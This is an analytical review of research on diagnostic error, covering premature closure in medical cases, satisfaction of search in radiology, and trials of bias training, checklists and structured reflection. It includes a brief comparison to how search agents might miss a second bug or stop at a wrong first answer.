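Al Essa and colleagues gave 12 written cases to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not begun clinical training. Some versions of each case contained a *salient distracting finding*, a detail that strongly suggests a disease the patient does not have. One case describes a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen who had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, and the researchers counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error caused by the distracting finding.

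The finding appeared at the beginning of the case, at the end, or not at all. Each student saw every case once, four in each version. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software timed each one. Two experts scored the student's diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0).

| Average result | No distracting finding | Finding at the end | Finding at the beginning |
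|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Errors that matched the finding | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Seconds per word | 0.490 | 0.463 | 0.436 |

The finding reduced accuracy whether it appeared early or late, with no significant difference between the two. Only the early version significantly shortened reading time compared with no finding. In a 150-word case, the students would have saved about 8 seconds out of 74. Al Essa and colleagues regard this as the first direct measurement of premature closure, although they accept that confirmation bias could also explain the result.

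The data do not clearly show that an early finding speeds up reading and a late one doesn't, because the reading time for the late version is exactly halfway between the other two. Students given the late version also did not read significantly faster, yet they made nearly as many errors that matched the finding as those given the early version. Faster reading is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these errors. At most, it might explain why the early version did slightly more harm, if it really did.

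The times for individual screens are better evidence of closure. On the physical examination screen, which came after the early finding, students spent 0.410 seconds per word instead of 0.486, a drop of 16%. One would expect this if some of them had already made up their minds. They were also 10% faster on the history screen, but that screen contained the finding itself, which may have been easy to read. Times for the laboratory results did not differ significantly.

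Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions could have amplified the effect. They asked students to imagine a busy emergency room, to work as quickly as possible, and to bear in mind that "the first impression is often correct". The students also knew little about the diseases, scoring only 0.27 without any distraction.

The students received all the information without having to ask questions or order tests, so the experiment can show that they skimmed evidence or did not take it into account, but not that they failed to look for it.

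### Would a perfect reasoner make the same mistake?

Norman's objection that a rational reasoner would also be misled is easy to see in the cirrhosis case, since a man who has had prostate cancer is more likely than other men to have it again. In Bayesian terms,

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

where each likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable a finding is under one diagnosis than under the other, given the findings already counted. Suppose the rest of a case favours the right diagnosis by 6 to 1. A finding that favours the wrong one by 10 to 1 changes the odds to 10 to 6 against the right diagnosis. The order in which the reasoner considers the findings makes no difference to the final odds.

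On Norman's account, a distracting finding should therefore reduce accuracy by the same amount wherever it appears. Norman reports confirming this prediction by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case. The students' errors fit the prediction quite well, since the proportion that matched the finding was 0.33 when the finding came early and 0.30 when it came late.

The researchers chose cases in which the finding was misleading, but in ordinary practice a history of cancer presumably helps doctors more often than it misleads them. Lower accuracy on these cases does not show that students gave the finding too much weight, because that depends on how much weight it deserved in each case, which someone would still have to work out.

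The reading times are harder for the Bayesian account to explain, because Norman's imagined reasoner always uses all the data and so has no reason to read faster. But a rational reasoner with limited time might read faster as one diagnosis becomes more probable, because further reading is less likely to change the answer. Such a reasoner could skim two more screens after an early finding, but little or nothing after a late one. With limited time added, the Bayesian account can explain the faster reading, and it would also predict somewhat lower accuracy in the early version.

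Whether the students skimmed too much depends on what they could have learned from the later screens. The lawyer had spider naevi (small clusters of widened blood vessels) and shrunken testicles, which point towards cirrhosis. Students had good reason to read the examination carefully if they knew what these signs meant, but would otherwise have gained little by reading it more slowly.

Results from more experienced doctors are harder for Norman to explain. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014) gave 12 cases to 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) in Rotterdam, using the same three versions. On the six complex cases, the residents were right 43% of the time without a distracting finding, 36% with a late one and 18% with an early one. The difference between early and late was highly significant, but the difference between late and none was not significant.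 Moving the finding from the end of the case to the beginning halved accuracy, although the order should not matter to someone who weighs all the evidence properly.

A newsletter, Patient Safety Solutions' *Diagnostic Error* (2014), reports that distracting findings made these residents take longer over their diagnoses, so skimming is not an obvious explanation either. In a later experiment at two Dutch university hospitals, 68 residents also took longer and were less confident when a case contained a distracting finding. These residents probably noticed that something did not fit and spent more time on it, but still often got the answer wrong. Al Essa and colleagues had considered this possibility, which they call competition between hypotheses, but their students read faster. The students may have known too little to notice the conflict, or they may have been following the instruction to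 hurry.

### How doctors bend later evidence

One explanation for the effect of order is that an early diagnosis changes how doctors interpret everything that follows. *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 102 physicians, who read three scenarios with two competing diagnoses each, such as diabetes or depression in a tired patient. The opening information favoured one diagnosis, and the physicians then rated which diagnosis each of a series of neutral findings supported. Another 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, outside the scenarios, so they had no leading diagnosis. *Distortion* is the difference between a physician's rating and this group's average, counted as positive if it favoured the leading diagnosis.

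The physicians did shift their ratings of neutral findings towards whichever diagnosis was leading. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) reanalysed two of the scenarios and found a small average shift of 1.38 points on a 21-point scale. But the shift was larger when physicians were more confident in the leading diagnosis, so small shifts could compound as each finding that seemed to support the diagnosis raised confidence in it and biased how physicians interpreted the next.

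This is hard to reconcile with Norman's rational reasoner, who would not change the odds after a neutral finding. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, found a similar departure from Bayes' rule in 55 residents who had already learned Bayesian reasoning. The odds that residents would diagnose a disease nearly tripled when the researchers added features that were typical of it but did not help distinguish it from other possible diagnoses.

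Some of the apparent distortion may still be reasonable. The comparison group rated the findings outside the scenarios, and a finding that is neutral by itself can favour one diagnosis when combined with others.

The third scenario ended with findings that opposed the initial diagnosis. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that 56% of the physicians who had initially leaned the way the researchers intended stayed with that diagnosis. The evidence was roughly balanced by the end, because the opposing findings were the same ones that had steered other physicians towards the rival diagnosis, so staying with the initial diagnosis was not necessarily stubborn. When members of the team repeated the scenario with two new groups of physicians and different rating scales, only about a third favoured the initial diagnosis at the end, while just over half favoured its rival. First impressions clearly influence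 how doctors read ambiguous findings, but doctors do not reliably hold on to them when there is strong evidence against them.

The way researchers ask for ratings also seems to change how doctors think. Nurek and Kostopoulou asked 50 family physicians to think aloud while rating findings. Half used a single scale that ran from one diagnosis to the other, and half rated the support for each diagnosis separately. The physicians using separate scales said that a finding did not support the trailing diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 7% for those using the single scale. They were also more critical of the leading diagnosis (14% compared with 3%). Doctors do not rate each finding in an ordinary consultation, so the laboratory figures may not match what happens there.

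### When doctors choose what to look for

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided what the doctors would see, so the results show little about how doctors search for information. Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, tracked how 84 family physicians gathered information about a patient whose symptoms could come from the heart or from the muscles and bones. The physicians needed to consider the heart problem because it could have been fatal, but 56% gave only the musculoskeletal diagnosis.

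Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016), in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, gave 148 family physicians a short description of a patient and asked them to choose between a common, harmless diagnosis and a rare, serious one. The physicians then clicked labelled buttons to reveal further findings, rated each finding, and stopped when they felt ready. The available findings could not rule out the serious disease, so the patient needed a referral to a specialist. Of the physicians who settled on the harmless diagnosis, 70% made no referral, compared with 3% of those who settled on the serious one.

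Physicians' initial diagnosis strongly predicted their final one, with an odds ratio of 4.78, and distortion of the findings statistically accounted for the whole relationship. Physicians who ended with the harmless diagnosis opened as many findings as those who ended with the serious one. This suggests that physicians erred mainly by failing to heed the findings they opened, rather than by opening too few. However, physicians who opened the same number of findings may have chosen different ones. Physicians also chose their own initial diagnosis, so those who began with the harmless one may have differed from the others in ways that affected both their ratings and their final diagnosis.

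Across the three experiments in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, however, physicians who were more certain at the start requested less information, evaluated it in a more biased way, and changed their diagnosis less often. The researchers controlled whether physicians received a list of suggested diagnoses, but not how certain the physicians were. Some of the confident physicians may have had good reasons to be confident, in which case requesting less information was sensible.

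### Bad habits or missing knowledge

Many writers attribute diagnostic errors to general faults in reasoning. *Demystifying cognitive bias in the diagnostic process for frontline clinicians and educators* (2025) calls biases unconscious patterns of thought that are "considered a major contributor to diagnostic error", and notes that researchers have described more than 100. If these faults are general, learning to pause should reduce errors with all kinds of diseases. But Norman quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who believed in such biases and thought little could be done about them without considerable effort.

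Al Essa and colleagues instead emphasise missing knowledge of the findings that distinguish a disease from others that look like it. If they are right, more thinking will help only doctors who already have this knowledge, and teaching will protect doctors only against confusing the diseases it covers.

An earlier experiment gives some support to both sides. *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the answers of 34 residents and 50 students who had diagnosed four cases quickly and four after structured reflection. To reflect, participants listed the findings for and against their first idea, then proposed alternatives and did the same for each. Reflection raised the share of correct diagnoses among residents from 43% to 52% and cut the share of errors that matched a distracting finding from 21% to 12%, but the students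 did not improve.

The residents evidently had knowledge they did not use when they hurried, which fits the idea of a reasoning fault. The students probably knew too little for reflection to help. The gain was modest, however, as distraction errors fell by only 13 out of 136 diagnoses. Experts also identified the distracting findings only after the experiment, so this study cannot show that those findings caused the errors.

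Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) measured knowledge directly in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*. Availability bias is the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. First, 62 residents reviewed cases of certain diseases. They then diagnosed new patients, some of whom had different diseases that looked similar. Finally, the residents took a rapid test of which findings belonged to which disease. The researchers split them into two groups by their scores on the findings that best separate look-alike diseases.

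Over four misleading cases, residents who scored lower on the knowledge test wrongly diagnosed the disease they had seen earlier 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times for those who scored higher. When they had not recently seen a similar disease, the two groups gave that wrong diagnosis about equally often (0.61 and 0.52 times). Both groups spent about 79 seconds on each misleading case, slightly longer than on the others, so the more knowledgeable residents did not do better by thinking for longer. The same pattern appeared with distracting findings in the experiment with 68 residents. But in the availability study, seeing a similar disease beforehand did not significantly increase errors among the residents overall, and those who scored higher on the knowledge test may have differed in other ways.

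*'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment that avoids that last problem. In it, 91 Brazilian residents practised telling apart either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. A week later, accuracy on misleading cases was 0.40 among residents who had practised with the relevant diseases and 0.24 among those who had practised with the other diseases. Both groups did the same kind of exercise, so a general habit of reflection should have helped them equally. This is the best evidence here that specific knowledge protects doctors from being misled.

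Both explanations can be true, since a doctor can lack knowledge about one disease and fail to use what they know about another. If Norman is right that some doctors respond correctly to misleading evidence, a reminder to reconsider or more teaching might not help them. They would need another finding that could distinguish the patient's disease from the one the evidence suggests.

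## Missed second abnormalities in radiology

In satisfaction of search, finding one abnormality leads a radiologist to miss a second, even when the first finding is correct. The name reflects a suggestion by Tuddenham (1962) and Smith (1967) that readers who have found one abnormality feel satisfied and stop looking. If they were right, this would be a form of premature closure that researchers could measure by timing how long readers search. But according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, nobody tested the explanation for about 30 years, and the results since then have been mixed.

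### The same image with and without a nodule

The first laboratory experiment was *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990). The researchers took X-ray images that already contained an abnormality and made a second version of each by adding a simulated nodule (a small, rounded spot) elsewhere. They analysed only readers' reports of the original abnormality. Since it was identical in both versions, any difference in how well readers detected it had to come from the nodule.

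Berbaum and colleagues used a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve to tell whether readers saw less or had become more cautious about reporting what they saw, which a count of misses would not show. Readers rate how confident they are that an abnormality is present. Each possible cut-off on that scale gives a hit rate (the share of real abnormalities reported) and a false alarm rate, and the curve plots one against the other. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Readers who only become more cautious move along the same curve, while readers who see less well have a lower curve.

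In the 1990 experiment, adding the nodule significantly lowered accuracy. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) reports a reanalysis of the early film studies and a new experiment, in which 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest images with and without a nodule. Half of the images contained another abnormality. The figures below are for the midpoint between the strictest and the most lenient cut-off.

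| Reports of something other than the nodule | Without nodule | With nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Film, real abnormalities | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| Film, false alarms | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Digital, real abnormalities | 34.6% | 29.0% |
| Digital, false alarms | 11.5% | 7.5% |

In both periods, the nodule led readers to miss roughly one in seven of the abnormalities they would otherwise have reported, and it also reduced false alarms. Accuracy fell on film, but this result did not replicate in the digital experiment, where accuracy did not change (P = .93). Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the effect had changed and said they did not know why. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues likewise found that the effect reduces both correct reports and false alarms.

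An unreported fracture has the same consequences for the patient whether the radiologist had become more cautious about reporting abnormalities or less accurate. But greater caution also spares some patients needless follow-up tests, so it is not obviously a mistake, while a loss of accuracy has no such benefit.

### Do readers stop early?

If satisfied readers stopped early, they would spend less time on images that contain an extra abnormality. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) tested this with ten readers in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*. In a typical 46-second inspection, readers found the extra abnormality, a nodule, at 18 seconds and the original abnormality at 25. Total search time was the same whether the image had two abnormalities, one or none.

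Many later writers thought this settled the matter. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* states that the idea that readers stop searching early "is not, in fact, correct". Berbaum and colleagues were less definite, since they still thought that readers' decisions to stop searching played a part.

Total time is a poor test because it includes time spent examining and reporting the nodule, which can offset a shorter search of everything else. *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (Caldwell, Ellingson and colleagues, 2013) used chest CT scans, where software can time each range of slices separately. When the scan contained added nodules, the readers (residents and fellows) spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed them and about 12 seconds less on the rest, but total time did not differ significantly.

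The same problem affects the 2015 result. Berbaum and colleagues argued that reduced search could not explain the radiologists' reluctance to report because inspection time had not changed. But the radiologists may have searched the rest of the image less in the same amount of time. This would reduce both hits and false alarms, since a reader who doesn't look at a region reports nothing there. On the CT scans, hits, false alarms and searching all decreased together.

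The newest experiment measures the search more directly. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each scene had a face that was easy to find, one that was hard to find, both or neither, and the versions of a scene were otherwise identical. Participants clicked on each face they found, answered a few questions about it, and resumed searching until they chose to end the trial. The researchers subtracted the time spent answering questions from the search time. They tested 60 people with no training in radiology and 18 radiologists, and asked them to average no more than 30 seconds per scene.

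The untrained participants found 58.3% of the hard faces when these appeared alone and 48.1% when the scene also had an easy face. When they missed a hard face, they stopped searching after 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face and after 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. The radiologists' detection rate fell further, from 68.5% to 50.0%. When they missed a hard face, they too stopped sooner if they had found the easy one (21 seconds compared with 32), although their times include some of the questions because of a programming error.

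This is good evidence that people stop earlier after a first find, but whether they stop *too* early is harder to say. The experiment's design implies that a scene with an easy face had a one-in-three chance of also containing a hard one, while a scene without an easy face had an even chance. Participants did not know these figures, but anyone who sensed that second faces were fairly rare had a good reason to move on. The untrained participants also received a flat payment, so they could save time by searching less without losing pay. They used only about 19 of their 30 seconds per scene, and could have found more faces if they had wanted to.

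It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from ending the search early. The effect tended to be smaller in participants who searched longer after finding an easy face, but search time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between people (r = −0.32). Hollingworth and colleagues did not control how long anyone searched. A stronger test would require everyone to continue for a fixed time after the first find.

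### Looking without seeing

Early stopping cannot explain a miss if the reader looked straight at the abnormality. Researchers who track eye movements distinguish three failures. In a *sampling error*, the reader's eyes never land on the abnormality. In a *recognition error*, they land on it too briefly for the reader to identify it. In a *decision error*, the reader looks long enough to identify it but decides it is not worth reporting.

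On chest X-rays, sampling errors seem to be uncommon. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues recorded where 20 radiologists looked on ten images with and without a nodule. The radiologists looked at the area around an abnormality for an average of 9.4 seconds when they missed it in an image with a nodule, and 9.5 seconds when they detected it in an image without one. In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search* (1995), Samuel and colleagues also tracked radiologists' eyes and found that about 90% of the abnormalities they missed had been in view. These radiologists spent less time on images with several abnormalities, but Adamo and colleagues consider the timing hard to interpret because the radiologists had at most 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials.

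Abdominal images gave the opposite result. Some patients receive a contrast medium, a substance that makes the gut stand out on an X-ray. Radiologists then report fewer abnormalities outside the gut, even though these are visible without contrast. In *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1996), ten radiologists spent significantly less time looking at the regions without contrast, and most of their misses there came from faulty scanning. The study used patients for whom the drop in reports had been largest, so the typical effect is probably smaller. This may also be a different phenomenon from the nodule effect, because a bright region can draw the eyes whether or not the radiologist has found anything in it.

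Separating recognition errors from decision errors is harder. Researchers usually assume that a reader who looked at an abnormality for longer than some cut-off time recognised it, but some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) instead asked 20 readers to say aloud what they were attending to and, separately, what they would report. If a reader never mentioned an abnormality, the researchers could infer that the reader had not recognised it. By this measure, most misses were recognition errors.

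However, talking aloud also shrank the effect. In the main analysis, the nodule no longer reduced accuracy, and only a more sensitive comparison of individual misses still showed a small effect. The researchers suspect that describing their attention made readers search more systematically. If so, the remaining errors may not be typical of those readers make in silence.

### Competing explanations

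Stopping does not explain recognition errors. One proposal is that finding one target creates a *perceptual set*, a readiness to see more of the same kind of thing. Adamo and colleagues describe a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target. Searchers missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first in colour or category, and fewest when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical targets, so perceptual set cannot be the whole explanation.

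Another proposal is that the first target uses up attention or memory. In an experiment covered by the same review, Cain and Mitroff removed the first target from the screen once searchers had found it, and the searchers then missed fewer second targets. They took this to mean that the found target had been taking up memory. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* (Adamo, Cain and Mitroff, 2013) linked some misses to a lapse known from other tasks, in which people often fail to notice a target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after another one. In a later experiment, clutter around a target made it harder to find after a first target but made no difference when it was the only one.

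Most of this work follows *Generalized "satisfaction of search"* (Fleck, Samei and Mitroff, 2010) in using untrained people and very simple images. Participants in that study looked for Ts among Ls, and some Ts were fainter than others. Across its ten experiments, misses depended on how common each kind of target was, how many targets people expected, and whether time limits or rewards put them under pressure. All of these should influence a sensible decision about when to stop. The experiments show that the effect isn't peculiar to radiologists, but not that it has the same causes when people read X-rays. In simple displays like these, searchers never looked at about half of the second targets they missed, a far higher share than on chest X-rays.

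Adamo, Cain and Mitroff preferred the name *subsequent search misses*, which does not assume a cause, because a reader can miss a second abnormality without being satisfied or stopping early. In their review, Adamo and colleagues found some support for all three explanations but concluded that none covers every result. They propose that people hold the first target in memory as a template for what to look for next, which would favour similar targets and use up memory. They describe this theory as largely untested.

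### How much of the effect is real?

Some of the laboratory effect is an artefact of how researchers calculated it. They typically measured how often people found the hard target after first finding the easy one. This excludes images in which people found the hard target first, which tend to be the ones where that target was easiest to see. Excluding them lowers the rate even if finding one target has no influence on finding the other.

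Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, worked out what rate to expect if there were no real effect. Hollingworth and colleagues use a version of their correction:

expected rate = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

In this formula, p is the share of hard targets that people find when these appear alone. Among cases in which people found both targets, q is the share in which they found the easy one first. For the untrained participants in the forest experiment, p was 0.58 and q was about 0.88, so the expected rate was about 55%, but they found 46%. Comparing 46% directly with the 58% for hard faces alone would have suggested a loss of 12 percentage points, of which about 3 were an artefact.

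After Becker and colleagues applied their correction to two of their own data sets, the modest effects in both were no longer significant. A larger effect in a published data set remained but shrank from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations. Small effects calculated without the correction are therefore unreliable. The bias does not affect the original radiology experiments, because they compared the same abnormality in both versions of an image, regardless of which abnormality the reader found first.

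### What the comparison with agents requires

The radiology findings are most relevant to agents that must find several things, such as every bug in a program or every company that meets some condition. After finding one kind of bug, an agent might write queries that find only more of that kind, much as perceptual set would predict. Explanations based on human memory and split-second lapses of attention are less likely to apply, because a search agent's first find stays in its written record.

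Researchers could test whether finding one bug makes an agent miss another by giving it the same program with and without an extra, obvious bug and checking how often it reports a subtler one. They would also need to count false reports, in case the agent had only become more cautious about reporting bugs. They should measure how much the agent searches after it has dealt with the first bug, since measuring total effort misled researchers in radiology. If second bugs are rare in the test, an agent that stops after one may be making a reasonable choice.

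The comparison fits less well if the question has a single answer. If Fuchs had been the right rabbi, the agent would have been right to stop once it had checked him properly, because there would have been nobody else to find. It went wrong because its first find was false. The nearest equivalent in radiology is a reader who mistakes something harmless for an abnormality and then misses a real cancer, which Hollingworth and colleagues single out as especially dangerous. The nodule experiments do not test this, because readers were right to report the nodule. A closer experiment would add a harmless spot that looks like a tumour to an image that also contains a real one, and measure how often readers who were fooled by the spot went on to find the real tumour.

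## Trials of checklists and other remedies in medicine

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports that researchers have proposed more than 40 ways to counter biases in diagnosis. Some are only general warnings to think more carefully. Others give doctors something new to think about, such as a list of possible diagnoses, or make them compare the evidence for several diagnoses. In experiments, the warnings have mostly failed, and the other remedies have done somewhat better. There are exceptions to both findings, and very few trials have measured errors in real patients.

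### Teaching doctors about biases

A *cognitive forcing strategy* is a habit of stopping to check for a particular bias, for example by always looking for another fracture after finding the first. For *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues taught such strategies to 145 final-year medical students in Canada. In a 90-minute seminar, the students learned about satisfaction of search and availability bias and practised on cases. Another 46 students had those 90 minutes for private study instead. Both groups took an exam more than three weeks later.

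Two of the exam cases had a second abnormality, such as a dislocated finger joint on an X-ray that also showed a broken bone in the hand. About half of the students looked for a second diagnosis (52% of those with the training and 48% of those without), and about half of those who looked found the right one. Two other cases had no second abnormality, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained students still named a second diagnosis.

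Students therefore reported a second diagnosis at least as readily when there was none as when there was one. Many of them evidently could not tell a real second abnormality from an imagined one, and a seminar about biases would not teach them that skill. But the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, since it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. Sherbino and colleagues also assigned students by the date of their emergency medicine placement, not at random.

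O'Sullivan and Schofield tested SLOW, a reminder for doctors to use during a case. It prompts them to ask whether they are *sure*, what is *lacking*, whether the *opposite* could be true, and what the *worst case* would be. Volunteers, from students to senior doctors, were randomly assigned to solve ten online cases with or without it. About three-quarters of the 300 volunteers dropped out or gave unusable answers, which left 37 in each group. Those with the tool solved an average of 2.8 cases, compared with 3.1 for those without it.

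The trial had fewer than half of the 168 participants the researchers had planned for. Even so, the result counts against the hoped-for benefit of about one extra correct answer in ten, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 fewer correct answers to 0.45 more. The tool did not significantly slow people down, so some may have clicked through the questions without thinking about them.

In separate interviews, doctors who used SLOW while thinking aloud liked it and felt that it made them more accurate, though their impression is weak evidence that it did. They also made safer plans for cases they had diagnosed wrongly, which a count of correct answers would not show.

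Reviews of bias training have found a similar gap between what people learn and how they perform. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, found six studies of courses. Three measured performance, such as diagnostic accuracy, and found no significant effect. The other three used questionnaires about thinking styles or knowledge of biases, and all found gains. Norman also sees little evidence that teaching people to recognise specific biases reduces errors.

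At least one trial is an exception. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about biases and ways to counter them made fewer errors on written cases than professionals without the training. The trial covered only bipolar disorder in children, so the training may also have taught participants something about how to diagnose it.

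### Lists of diagnoses to consider

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) divides diagnostic checklists into *process-focused* ones, which concern how the doctor reasons, and *content-specific* ones, which name diseases or findings. TWED is a process-focused checklist. According to *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a 2026 review, it prompts doctors to consider threats, what else the illness might be, whether the evidence is sufficient, and what might be influencing their judgement.

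Results for mnemonic checklists are inconsistent. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* mentions one that improved students' decisions in written cases. In *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* (2017), a tutorial on a mnemonic checklist did not significantly change the total scores of 88 final-year students.

The most informative experiment on lists of diagnoses comes from *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly assigned 90 fourth-year students in Berlin to different instructions for diagnosing six simulated patients with breathlessness. The students chose from 30 tests and could stop whenever they liked. Some only had to name a final diagnosis. Others were prompted to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered.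 The rest had the same prompt and a list of 17 possible diagnoses, with a warning that the right one might be missing. The list included the right diagnosis for three of their six cases.

| Instructions | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Minutes per case | Confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a diagnosis | 49% | – | 2:59 | 59 |
| Prompt only | 53% | 69% | 3:28 | 65 |
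| Prompt and list without the right diagnosis | 43% | 66% | 4:20 | 68 |
| Prompt and list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 3:52 | 73 |

The prompt alone made no significant difference. Students who received it wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it as their final answer in only 53%. In at least 16% of cases, then, they considered the right diagnosis and rejected it, so thinking of more alternatives would not have helped.

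A list containing the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 22 percentage points compared with the prompt alone. The share of cases in which students wrote down the right diagnosis also rose, by 20 points. These similar gains suggest that the list worked mainly by bringing the right diagnosis to mind.

Kämmer and colleagues question the overall benefit of such lists because no list can include every diagnosis. But their own figures suggest that a list can be useful even if it is far from complete. If it contains the right diagnosis in a proportion c of cases, students who use it should be right in a proportion

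0.75c + 0.43(1 − c)

of them. This is higher than the 0.49 achieved without a prompt or list once c is above about 0.19. A sensible list of common causes should do much better than that. However, these students knew that the list might omit the answer, and it did so half of the time. Doctors who had come to trust a more reliable list might be less willing to look beyond it.

The lists did not significantly change how many tests the students ordered or how relevant those tests were. All groups ordered between 22 and 24 of the 30 tests on average, so they had little room to order more. Students also ordered more tests and spent longer on the cases they got wrong, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each case. If stopping too early had been their main problem, one would expect fewer tests and less time on those cases.

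An experiment with 188 Japanese medical students compared a list of diagnoses with a general checklist about biases. The students diagnosed five written cases quickly, then tried again after reading each checklist. In the group that read the general checklist first, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 60% to 62%, then to 67% after the list of diagnoses. In the group that read the list of diagnoses first, the share rose from 53% to 59%, then to 60% after the general checklist.

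The list of diagnoses added five or six points whichever checklist came first, while the general checklist added one or two. Every student tried each case several times, so part of the improvement could come from having another look, but the general checklist also gave students another look and helped much less. The benefit of the list came from the three hard cases, and students did slightly worse on the two easy ones after reading it.

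### Checklists for electrocardiograms

Some content-specific checklists list the features of an electrocardiogram (ECG) that doctors should inspect. Early results were encouraging. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites earlier studies in which doctors made fewer errors when they used a checklist to review their ECG readings or heart valve examinations. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, also reports that checklists improved accuracy in two Canadian cardiology studies.

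Later trials found no clear benefit. In one, 61 trainee doctors each read 20 ECGs and then reviewed their answers. Some used a checklist of ECG features, some used a checklist of biases, and the rest were only told to check carefully. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Trainees changed 97 of their 1,220 answers, and those answers contained an average of 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after it. The bias checklist did not help even on ECGs the researchers had chosen as likely to trigger the biases it described.

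Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, gave ten children's ECGs to 31 primary care paediatricians in Spain. Seventeen of them used a checklist of ten findings linked to sudden cardiac death, which also named the heart conditions each finding might indicate. They detected 72.5% of the dangerous ECGs, while those without the checklist detected 79.2%, but the difference was not significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of at least 15 points in accuracy, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm.

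These results show that specific content is not enough to make a checklist work. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist cannot make up for a lack of expertise. For example, their checklist includes looking for an abnormal Q wave, but a reader who has trouble recognising one will still miss it. Using a list of diagnoses takes less skill, at least for someone who knows the diseases and has merely failed to think of one.

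A checklist may also work better if the doctor can go back to the evidence. In one study that Lambe and colleagues reviewed, a checklist helped only the participants who could look at the case again. A doctor who checks an answer from memory can rely only on what they noticed the first time.

### Comparing the evidence for each diagnosis

In structured reflection, doctors weigh the findings for and against each diagnosis. This helped residents but not students in the experiment by Mamede, Splinter and colleagues. Lambe and colleagues found five studies of guided reflection, and all reported some benefit, though in one the benefit was limited to complex cases. The results for students were mixed, and Kämmer and colleagues cite a later study that found no effect in medical students.

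Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, combined the results of reflection studies and found an average effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). This effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.38 means that the average person who reflected did better than about 65% of those who did not. Prakash and colleagues could not calculate a similar figure for any other remedy because of problems with the studies' methods.

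Another review, *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, reports odds ratios of 2.03 and 2.31 for two groups of residents, which would be a much larger benefit, but these figures are probably average scores that the review mislabelled. Their confidence intervals are exactly symmetrical, which is normal for averages and unusual for odds ratios.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the evidence for reflection. Overlapping research teams ran four of the five studies that Lambe and colleagues found. Some of the studies compared reflection with an instruction to diagnose quickly from first impressions, which may have made the comparison group do worse than usual. Doctors who reflect also spend more time on the case, and Lambe and colleagues call for further research to separate the effect of the structure from that of the extra time.

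Extra time probably does not explain all of the benefit. In another experiment in their review, which compared forms of reflection, participants who received cues or saw a worked example were more accurate than those who reflected freely.

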